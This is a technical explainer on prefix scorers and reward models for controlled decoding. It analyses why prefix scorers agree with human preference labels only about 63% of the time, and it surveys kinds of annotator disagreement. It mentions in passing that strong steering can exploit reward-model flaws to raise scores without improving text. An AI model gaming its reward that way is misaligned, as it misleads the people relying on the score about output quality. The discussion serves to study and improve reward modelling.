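# Noisy preference labels and the accuracy of prefix scorers

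## Preference labels, reward models and prefix scorers

A prefix scorer is a model that rates an unfinished response by how well the finished one is likely to score. Developers use prefix scorers to steer a language model while it generates text, without changing the model itself. Training usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the reward model's score for a finished response from the unfinished one.

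Errors can enter at any of these steps. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained prefix scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorers agreed with human preferences on about 63% of test pairs, clearly less often than the reward model they learned from. The researchers suspected label noise, meaning any difference between the preferences recorded and those that should have been recorded. That explanation is plausible, but predicting a score from the opening of a text may also be harder than scoring the whole text, and clean labels would not remove that difficulty.

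### From preference pairs to a reward model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the model then runs again on the longer text, until the draw is a special marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these steps:

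$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

These probabilities reflect how common each continuation was in the training text, which is only loosely related to how much people would like it. Preference pairs provide information about what people like. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the one an annotator preferred.

Mudgal and colleagues took their pairs from a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, and at each turn the interface showed them two possible responses. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest one. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one, so the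 other response counts as preferred in training. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also rate the strength of their preference, but the team used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences, and treated every remaining pair as a binary choice of equal weight. The first two rounds of collection gave about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

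The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and some ambiguity. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident but wrong answer.

A preference pair also gives neither response a grade. To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that is familiar from ranking players by their match results. It assumes that every response has a score $r$, and that the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

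$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

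The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives, this amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the Bradley–Terry loss

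$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. If the model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it puts the preferred response two points behind, 2.13.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses follows a logistic distribution. The paper also notes that, unlike a competitor in sport, a response in a preference dataset typically appears in just one comparison. By contrast, a public ranking of 130 chatbots could draw on more than 1.7 million comparisons. The reward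 model therefore has to infer scores from features that responses share, and there are no repeated comparisons of a particular pair to average out a mistaken label.

The assumption works fairly well, at least on data like the training data. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models agreed with the labels at each score difference. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

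Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a scorer's quality, is the share of labelled pairs in which the scorer rates the preferred response higher. Random guessing would give 0.5, so a scorer at 0.63 is 13 points above chance. The measure ignores how far apart the scores are, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right if its job is to pick out good responses. A more serious limitation is that pairwise accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so ranking a mislabelled pair correctly counts as an error.

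### The value of an unfinished response

A reward model scores complete responses. Steering generation requires scoring partial responses, and the reward model's output halfway through does not provide a usable score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven standard reward models of various sizes and tested them on complete responses and on only the first half of each. Pairwise accuracy was between 84% and 94% on the complete responses and between 48% and 60% on the halves, which is about chance for most of the models. Accuracy fell because the training loss uses only the output at the last token and leaves the outputs at all earlier positions unconstrained. The first halves did contain usable information, since the largest model reached about 89% on them when trained with a different method.

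One could instead sample completions of the response from the language model, called rollouts, and score the finished responses. This takes a lot of compute. With 200 candidate tokens at each step and ten rollouts per candidate, a 100-token response would take 200,000 rollouts. A prefix scorer replaces the rollouts with one prediction per candidate.

The thing to predict is the value function. Call a prompt together with the first part of a response a prefix, and call the frozen language model that generates the text the base model. The value of a prefix is the expected final reward when the base model completes it:

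$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\,y_{t+1}, y_{t+2}, \dots \sim p}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

As a toy example of the computation, suppose someone asks for comments on an essay, every response has exactly two tokens, and the base model can produce only four responses.

| First token | Its probability | Second token | Its probability after the first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | gladly | 0.25 | 4 |
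| Yes | 0.6 | whatever | 0.75 | 0 |
| Perhaps | 0.4 | tomorrow | 0.5 | 3 |
| Perhaps | 0.4 | not | 0.5 | 1 |

The value of the prefix ending in "Yes" is the average reward of its completions, weighted by how often the base model produces them: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1. For "Perhaps" it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Averaging these two values in the same way gives the value of the bare prompt, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

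"Perhaps" has the higher value even though the best response of all begins with "Yes", because this base model usually spoils that opening. A politer base model that followed "Yes" with "gladly" three times out of four would raise the value of the same prefix from 1 to 3. So a value describes a prefix and a base model together, and it can differ a good deal from the quality of the words already on the page. (Other definitions of a prefix's score exist, and they can rank prefixes differently.)

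With a real vocabulary and responses of realistic length, there are too many completions to list. A prefix scorer is a trained approximation of the value function, typically another language model with a numerical output at each token.

### Three ways of using the scores

The most direct use of a prefix scorer is token-by-token reweighting. At each step, the procedure multiplies the base model's probability for every candidate token $z$ by a factor that grows with the value of the resulting prefix, and then rescales the products so that they sum to one:

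$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\; e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{\le t},\, z)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves the base model unchanged. In the toy example, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises the probability of "Perhaps" from 0.40 to about 0.64. If the base model then chooses the second token as before, the expected reward rises from 1.4 to about 1.64. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off at each token between expected reward and distance from the base model. The proof assumes the true value function, but in practice a trained scorer must be used instead.

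Blockwise selection makes fewer and larger decisions. The base model samples K short continuations, for example of 32 tokens each, the prefix scorer rates the K resulting prefixes, and the procedure keeps the best one. These steps repeat from the end of the chosen prefix until the response ends. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reweighting also depends on how far apart they are.

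Best-of-K applies the same idea to complete responses. The base model generates K responses, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Best-of-K needs no prefix scorer, so it is a natural baseline. However, the user must wait until all K responses are complete before seeing any text, while blockwise selection can show text after each block.

All three methods can buy more reward by moving further from what the base model would have written, so a fair comparison has to take that distance into account. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. If $\pi$ is the distribution of responses under steering, then

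$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is the average increase in log probability that steering gives to responses sampled from the steered system. It is zero if steering changes nothing. In the toy example, reweighting the first token produces a divergence of about 0.12. For best-of-K, the divergence is at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$, or about 0.64 for K = 4 and 1.84 for K = 16. Blockwise selection can add up to that amount with every block, so four blocks at K = 4 may produce a divergence of up to about 2.5.

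Mudgal and colleagues treat a large divergence as a warning that the base model's other abilities may be deteriorating, or that the steering may be exploiting flaws in the reward model, raising the score without improving the text. They therefore kept the divergence below 10.

### Origins, and the connection with critics

Learned prefix scorers in their present form date from Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021). The name is short for "Future Discriminators for Generation". Yang and Klein wanted text with a chosen attribute $a$, such as a formal tone, and trained a classifier to estimate from each prefix whether the finished text would have it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the next token:

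$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid y_{\le t})\; P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

This is the reweighting formula again, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability in place of $\lambda V$. In one test, the models completed rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line needed the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending. The steered model succeeded on 44% of the couplets, a model fine-tuned on the task on 21%, and the base model on none. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" would have fitted the sentence after seven syllables, but the steered model produced "pretty" first, so the rhyme fell on the tenth.

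The idea is somewhat older. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained a network to predict properties of a finished output, such as its length or a translation-quality score, from each of its prefixes. They added the weighted prediction to the log-probability of the next token and described the result as a simple version of actor-critic reinforcement learning.

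In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers update the language model so that its responses earn higher reward. One of the main algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward still to come from each position in a response. PPO uses these estimates to judge whether a response turned out better or worse than expected. When the only reward arrives at the end of the response and later rewards count in full, the critic's target is the expected final reward of a prefix. Nikulkov trained a single network to give meaningful scores at every token, then froze it and used it as both reward model and critic, and the language model reached comparable reward.

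Findings about critics therefore bear on prefix scorers, although a critic's target shifts as the language model changes during training, while a prefix scorer's target is fixed because its base model is fixed. Critics have a mixed reputation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, does without one and compares several complete responses to the same prompt. The reasons Lambert gives for dropping the critic are that this saves memory and that researchers have not settled on a good way to train a value function from a language model.

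## The accuracy gap in the controlled decoding experiment

The 63% figure comes from a small check in a study that was mainly about steering. Mudgal and colleagues measured the pairwise accuracy of their prefix scorers on complete responses and described this as a sanity check. A scorer needs to do well on it to be reliable in practice, but doing well doesn't guarantee reliability.

### One reward model, two prefix scorers

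The base model, the reward model and the prefix scorers were all versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small language model from Google. The researchers first trained the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together, using a single output for both qualities and a Bradley–Terry pairwise loss. They trained it for one epoch and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on an evaluation set.

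The finished reward model then scored responses to prompts from a corpus of Reddit conversations, and the prefix scorers learned from those scores. This stage used neither human labels nor comparisons between responses. A scorer processed one response at a time and learned to assign a number to each prefix of that response.

The team trained two scorers, which differ in the number they have to match. CD-FUDGE (CD stands for controlled decoding) adapts the method of Yang and Klein, with the reward model's score for the finished response as the target in place of their yes-or-no attribute. For a response of $T$ tokens the loss is

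$$L_{\text{FUDGE}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $V_\theta$ is the scorer and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. A training target of this kind, equal to the final reward of a sampled completion, is a Monte Carlo target. In the toy example above, the prefix "Yes" would come with the target 4 whenever "gladly" followed and with 0 whenever "whatever" followed. No single prediction fits both. The average squared error is smallest at 1, the mean of the targets weighted by how often they occur, and 1 is also the true value of the prefix.

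CD-Q takes its name from deep Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method that inspired it. It doesn't wait for the outcome of a particular completion. Its target is the scorer's own estimate one token later, averaged over every token the base model might produce next:

$$L_{\text{Q}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_z p(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z) & t < T \\ r(x,y) & t = T \end{cases}$$

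This is a bootstrapped target. Each update treats $v_t$ as a fixed number and moves the prediction towards it. In the toy example, the scorer must first learn that "Yes gladly" earns 4 and "Yes whatever" earns 0. After that, the target for "Yes" is always their weighted average, 1. Information about the reward thus spreads backwards from the end of the response, along with any errors in the later estimates. CD-FUDGE's targets vary more than CD-Q's but are correct on average, whereas the accuracy of CD-Q's targets depends on the scorer that produces them.

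The two losses are the same at the last token, because both use the reward itself as the target there. The accuracy check used only complete responses, so it tested the scorers at the one position where their targets agree.

### The size of the gap

Mudgal and colleagues reported the following pairwise accuracies on 1,500 of Anthropic's labelled pairs.

| Scorer | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
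|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70.9% | 80.4% |
| CD-Q | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| CD-FUDGE | 62.9% | 63.2% |

A different draw of 1,500 test pairs would have given slightly different figures. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 1.2 points for all three test results. CD-Q trails the reward model by 7.8 points. If the two made their mistakes independently, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.7 points, so the gap is more than four and a half times as large as its error. Even in the least favourable case, in which the two never misjudge the same pair, the ratio would be 3.7. Chance in the choice of test pairs does not produce a gap like that.

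The scorers' accuracies differ by 0.2 points, or about three pairs out of 1,500, too small a difference to show which target is better.

The reward model's accuracy fell from 80% on the pairs it was trained on to 71% on new ones, which means that it had partly memorised its training labels. The prefix scorers show no such fall because they were never trained on Anthropic's pairs, so even the training column tests them on new pairs. All four of their results lie within a point of each other.

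Sampling error does not account for chance in training, so another training run might have given different scores. A 2023 version of the same paper provides a second comparison, using a reward model trained for harmlessness alone and only 500 test pairs. The reward model scored 0.696, the FUDGE-style scorer 0.626 and the forerunner of CD-Q 0.588. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the FUDGE-style scorer's lead over the other scorer could easily be chance. But both scorers were again well below the reward model they learned from.

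An accuracy of 63% is low for these data. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an ensemble of five reward models built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about 300 million parameters each. The ensemble was trained directly on Anthropic's pairs and reached 66% on the 8,552 test pairs. The standard reward model that Nikulkov trained on the same dataset in 2026 reached 72%. Direct training on the labels therefore gives between 66% and 72% across a wide range of models. The reward model of Mudgal and colleagues is near the top of that range, and their prefix scorers are below it.

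### The noise explanation

Mudgal and colleagues explained the weak results in one sentence, attributing them to "the noisy nature of the training data", and suggested value-learning methods better suited to noisy rewards as a topic for future work. Label noise can explain the gap only if the human labels are noisy, the noise reaches the numbers the scorers learn from, and it harms the scorers more than the reward model.

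The labels are noisy, which limits how high any scorer's measured accuracy can go. But the reward model and the prefix scorers were tested on the same labels, and random errors in those labels shrink the measured gap between two scorers, so they cannot have created this one. Suppose that one test label in ten were reversed at random and the better scorer had a true lead of 10 points. It would keep that lead on the correctly labelled pairs but trail by 10 points on the reversed pairs, where every correct ranking counts as a mistake. Its measured lead would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points.

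Noise in the training labels reaches the prefix scorers only through the reward model, which, once trained, is a fixed function that always gives the same response the same score. A reversed label slightly distorts this function, and its effect is mixed with those of many thousands of other labels. It doesn't reverse the target for a particular Reddit response. A prefix scorer that perfectly copied the reward model's scores on complete responses would copy these distortions too, and its accuracy would be exactly 70.9%. The inherited errors therefore account for the gap between 100% and 71%, and the further drop to 63% must come from differences between the scorer and the reward model.

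A rough calculation gives the extent of the departure. Assume that the scorer reverses the teacher's ranking on some share $d$ of the pairs, and does so equally often whether the teacher was right or wrong. Its accuracy is then

$$0.709\,(1-d) + 0.291\,d = 0.709 - 0.418\,d$$

which equals 0.631 when $d$ is about 0.19. So the scorer would have to disagree with its own teacher on nearly one pair in five. If the reversals were concentrated among close calls, where the teacher is probably wrong more often, the share would have to be higher still. Comparing the scorer's rankings directly with the reward model's would measure this without involving any human labels, but the paper reports only agreement with the labels.

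The claim that label noise hurts a prefix scorer more than a reward model could still be true. A reward model that has fitted many mistaken labels may react to accidental features of wording, which would make its scores harder for a second network to learn from examples. The drop from 80% to 71% is consistent with some such fitting. However, accidental features help little on new pairs, so a scorer that failed to learn them would lose little accuracy there. The scorer must also have missed some of what the reward model had correctly learned. The 2023 results also suggest this. The reward model in those results had hardly memorised anything, with 71.0% accuracy on training pairs and 69.6% on test pairs, yet the scorers trailed it by 7 and 11 points. A proper test would vary the amount of label noise and check whether the gap grows with it, which Mudgal and colleagues did not do.

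"Noisy training data" could also include uncertainty about how a prefix will continue. This uncertainty cannot directly lower accuracy on complete responses, because nothing remains to be generated and the value therefore equals the reward, whichever base model is used. Strictly, this holds only once the end-of-response marker is in place. Nikulkov found that scores often jump at that marker, since until then the response could still continue with a correct or mistaken statement. Uncertainty about continuations could still lower accuracy indirectly, because the same network weights produce the scores for complete and incomplete text.

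### Other explanations

The scorers had the same network size as their teacher but differed from it in more than their exposure to noise. They learned from different texts and with a different loss, and they had to score every prefix as well as the complete response.

Reddit conversations differ greatly from the crowdworkers' dialogues with an assistant in Anthropic's dataset, so training on Reddit prompts may have given a scorer few examples of the kind of response in the test pairs. Reward models are sensitive to changes like this. When Nikulkov tested standard reward models on Anthropic's pairs, the ones trained on two other preference datasets reached only 62% and 58%, against 72% for the one trained on Anthropic's own data. A loss of 10 to 14 points would more than account for the gap in the controlled decoding experiment. The comparison probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar text,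 because those datasets also had their own labels, which reflected a different standard for a good response. The prefix scorers were trained indirectly on Anthropic's standard, so only the text was unfamiliar.

The form of the loss could also matter. The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, so pairwise training leaves the general level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. A prefix scorer trained with squared error has to reproduce that level, although it doesn't affect the accuracy check. Suppose the reward model gives two responses 5.2 and 5.0. A scorer that outputs 5.0 and 5.1 has squared errors of only 0.04 and 0.01 but ranks the pair incorrectly, while one that outputs 3.2 and 3.0 has a squared error of 4 on each response but ranks the pair correctly.

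Theoretical work partly supports the distinction. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not which response a selection procedure picks. The paper therefore measures a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which response in a pair is better, and argues that this error may be much smaller than the squared error when the model has learned from comparisons. However, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) derives an upper limit on pairwise error from the squared error on single responses, so a scorer whose squared error is small enough must also rank well. The two results are compatible, because squared error becomes a poor guide to ranking when the typical error is as large as the typical difference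 between two responses to one prompt. This can happen with preference pairs, which often consist of fairly similar responses.

Experiments also don't clearly show which loss is better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons between training on pairs and training on individual scores. Pairwise training did better in one study of mathematical reasoning and in another that ranked recordings by speech quality. Neither approach was consistently better in experiments with Atari games, and in a set of ranking experiments the better approach depended on a technical choice in the model. The switch to squared error may have made the prefix scorers somewhat less accurate, but these results aren't enough to estimate by how much.

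A prefix scorer also has to learn to score unfinished text. Both losses weight every position equally, so for a response of 100 tokens, 99 of the 100 terms concern unfinished text and only one concerns the complete response, which is what the check uses. Nikulkov's experiments suggest that this extra learning need not reduce accuracy. Nikulkov added two penalties to the usual pairwise loss. One pulls the score of every prefix towards the final score, much as CD-FUDGE does, and the other pulls it towards the score one token later, which resembles CD-Q. With small weights on both, accuracy on complete responses from Anthropic's test data was 72.5%, compared with 72.2% without the penalties.

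Larger weights did cause damage. On a different dataset, with the labels unchanged, Nikulkov varied the weight of the penalty that ties each prefix to the final score:

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on complete responses | Accuracy on first halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 65.4% |

So a network can lose 20 points of accuracy on complete responses without any additional labelling errors. The prefix scorers of Mudgal and colleagues were an extreme case in one respect, since they were trained with no pairwise loss to preserve the rankings. But the parallel is loose, because Nikulkov's penalty uses the model's own final score as its target, which changes during training, whereas CD-FUDGE learns from the fixed scores of a frozen teacher.

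Mudgal and colleagues did not run the comparisons that would separate these explanations. Training a scorer on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues would show how much of the gap comes from the change of text. Keeping the Reddit text but training on the teacher's rankings of pairs would show how much comes from the change of loss. Training only on complete responses would show how much comes from having to learn about prefixes.

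### Predicting length, where the reward is exact

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating one of the causes. Here the aim was to make responses longer, and the reward was a simple formula:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{T}{1024}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. There are no annotators, no labels and no reward model, so label noise is zero by construction. The researchers trained both kinds of prefix scorer on this reward and then asked them to predict the length of complete responses from the test portion of the Reddit corpus. The change of text between training and testing, which complicates the preference result, is therefore absent too.

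The researchers plotted the predictions in order of the responses' actual length. CD-Q's predictions followed the true lengths much more closely than CD-FUDGE's, especially in showing which of two responses was longer. CD-FUDGE's predictions were noisy, and the researchers suspected that this was why it did poorly at blockwise selection for length. They called CD-Q's predictions "much better aligned", but the evidence is a plot, with no pairwise accuracy to compare with the 63% on preferences.

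The two scorers were trained on different targets. Both used squared error and both had to learn about every prefix, so neither of these features can explain the accuracy gap. Early in a conversation, the words "I think" may open a response of 5 tokens or one of 200. CD-FUDGE is trained on whichever length happened to occur, while CD-Q is trained on an average over possible next tokens. The test, however, used complete responses, whose length a scorer could in principle find by counting tokens. The noisy targets for unfinished text apparently made CD-FUDGE's predictions for finished text less accurate too, which can happen because the same weights produce both.

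Noise in a scorer's training targets can therefore reduce its accuracy on complete responses even when every reward is correct. This broadly supports the researchers' suspicion, although the noise here came from randomness in the continuations rather than errors in the labels. It explains the preference experiment less well. If erratic targets had been the main problem there, CD-Q should have beaten CD-FUDGE again, but the two finished about three pairs apart. Perhaps errors in CD-Q's own estimates cancelled its advantage when the reward was harder to predict than length. Alternatively, most of the loss may have come from something the two scorers shared, such as the Reddit prompts or the squared error.

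## Kinds of label noise and the accuracy ceiling they set

Researchers use "label noise" for at least four things: mistakes, near-ties, lasting disagreements between people, and biases that many annotators share. More careful labeling would remove the mistakes but not the lasting disagreements. These kinds of noise also set different limits on a scorer's accuracy, so how much a scorer can still improve can't be judged from an agreement figure alone.

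### Mistakes, near-ties, values and biases

A mistaken label is one that the annotator would withdraw after a closer look. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed, but it says there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The researchers consider the honest non-answer better, but a hurried annotator could easily choose the second response. Their crowdworkers did often prefer responses with web links that didn't work.

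In a near-tie, the two responses are so close in quality that an annotator's choice is almost random. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes two summaries of a Reddit post by someone planning a wedding. One covers more of the writer's worries but invents doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and offending a future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one.

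Other disagreements last because people want different things. A chatbot could answer the message "I'm struggling with a loss" with words about faith or with secular comfort. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate how two groups of users can hold opposite preferences without anyone making a mistake. Its survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that the values people preferred in responses varied widely within every country.

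A single round of votes can't separate these cases. The wedding summaries may be a near-tie for every annotator, or some annotators may firmly put accuracy first and others coverage. Asking the same people again helps, because choices on a near-tie will often change while firm preferences should not. But choices can also change for other reasons. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The researchers attributed this to the annotator becoming stricter about errors, not to ambiguity in the images.

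A systematic bias pushes many annotators in the same direction, so their labels can agree and still be wrong. The usual example is a bias toward longer responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one of 356 words and one of 53. If annotators choose the longer response because it looks thorough, even though the shorter one would serve the user better, their labels are biased.

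Bias toward longer text is hard to measure because longer text is sometimes better. In the OpenAI summarisation study, annotators rated the first three sentences of news articles at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries, which were shorter, at 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer than the reference summaries. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, their rating fell to 5.68, so length accounted for about four-fifths of the difference. But longer summaries also covered more of the article, which annotators were told to reward.

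Not every suspected bias appears in every dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested for a preference for responses that agree with the user. In 9,432 English comparisons from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, the chosen response was the more agreeable one 16.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 15.7% of the time.

### The case for keeping disagreement

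Whether a lasting disagreement counts as noise depends on what the labels should record. A minority vote is an error if the aim is to learn what the majority wants, but a correct label if the aim is to learn what each person wants.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. If people disagree about how often a name appears in a document, someone has made a mistake, because there is only one right answer. Recognising sexist language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so disagreement there carries information about how views differ. Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement with detailed rules, citing a team that classified television programmes by violence and achieved high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series. They also reject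 treating every label as equally valid, because people make mistakes in subjective tasks too.

This debate predates reward models for chatbots. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites 2015 work in which Aroyo and Welty criticised the idea that every item has a single true label.

The Bradley–Terry model can use disagreement directly. If 70% of people prefer one response, its score should be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the other's. A majority label loses this information because it is the same for a 70% vote as for a unanimous one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore uses the share of votes as the training label, which requires several annotators per pair.

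### How often annotators agree

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of the crowdworkers on about 320 test pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Average agreement was about 63%, with a standard error of roughly 2.7 points. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually hard, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Only one person labelled each prompt, so we don't know how often two crowdworkers would agree.

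The figure is low considering that the dataset leaves out the weakest preferences, possibly because the team selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. The responses in each pair may also be unusually similar. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found many more pairs of similar responses in Anthropic's data than in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset.

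Shen and colleagues quote agreement of 76% for summarisation and 73% for general instructions. The original studies give several figures for each task. In the summarisation study, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of the pairs in one subset, excluding cases in which either side was indifferent. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Across the training data, annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. Agreement was about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

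*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports how often annotators agreed with each other on general instructions. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not gone through the screening test agreed 77.3%.

Newer datasets with several annotators per pair often report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance. When two labels are equally common, chance gives 50% agreement, and κ equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers compared pairs of app screens and agreed 62.4% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.248. Preference datasets often use a weighted κ that penalises large disagreements on a rating scale more than small ones, and those values can't be converted into percentages this way.

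Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control. But they also kept only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropped the pairs on which even these differed widely, so some of the high agreement comes from this selection.

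Better procedures can remove some of the disagreement. During work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, partly because the project replaced an overly simple division of answers into harmful and harmless. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed on about 95% of pairs after discussing them, compared with 65–80% without discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead someone to give up a real preference.

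### Reward models on contested pairs

With access to the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues could study disputed pairs directly. They picked out pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, and ignored those with nothing more than ties and slight preferences. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of them and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. The most common were:

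| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that personal taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They judged the causes from their own reading of the pairs, and they agreed with each other only moderately (κ of about 0.6). Still, errors played a part in at most a quarter of the contested pairs, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

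The team also trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's average annotator ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on a winner, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The difference was nearly as large, 1.34 points, when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, compared with 0.86 points when most annotators called the pair a tie.

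A further test measured whether a small score difference could at least warn that a pair was contested. It used the probability that a contested pair would have a smaller difference than an uncontested one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. This probability was between 0.44 and 0.49 for Bradley–Terry models, whether they were trained on majority votes or on every individual label. Models that predicted an average and a spread for each response did somewhat better, with 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred response just as accurately.

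A prefix scorer trained on an ordinary reward model's scores receives equally firm targets whether or not annotators disagreed about a response. The scores retain little information about that disagreement, so a better training method is unlikely to recover it from them.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that an annotator drawn at random from the pool prefers the first response of a pair with probability $p$. A scorer that ranks this response higher matches a single label with probability $p$, and a scorer that ranks the other one higher matches it with probability $1-p$. The best possible scorer always sides with the more popular response, so its expected accuracy is

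$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\, 1-p)\big]$$

where the average is over all pairs. If $p$ is 4/7 for the wedding summaries, as the seven votes suggest, even a perfect scorer would match only 57% of labels on pairs like that.

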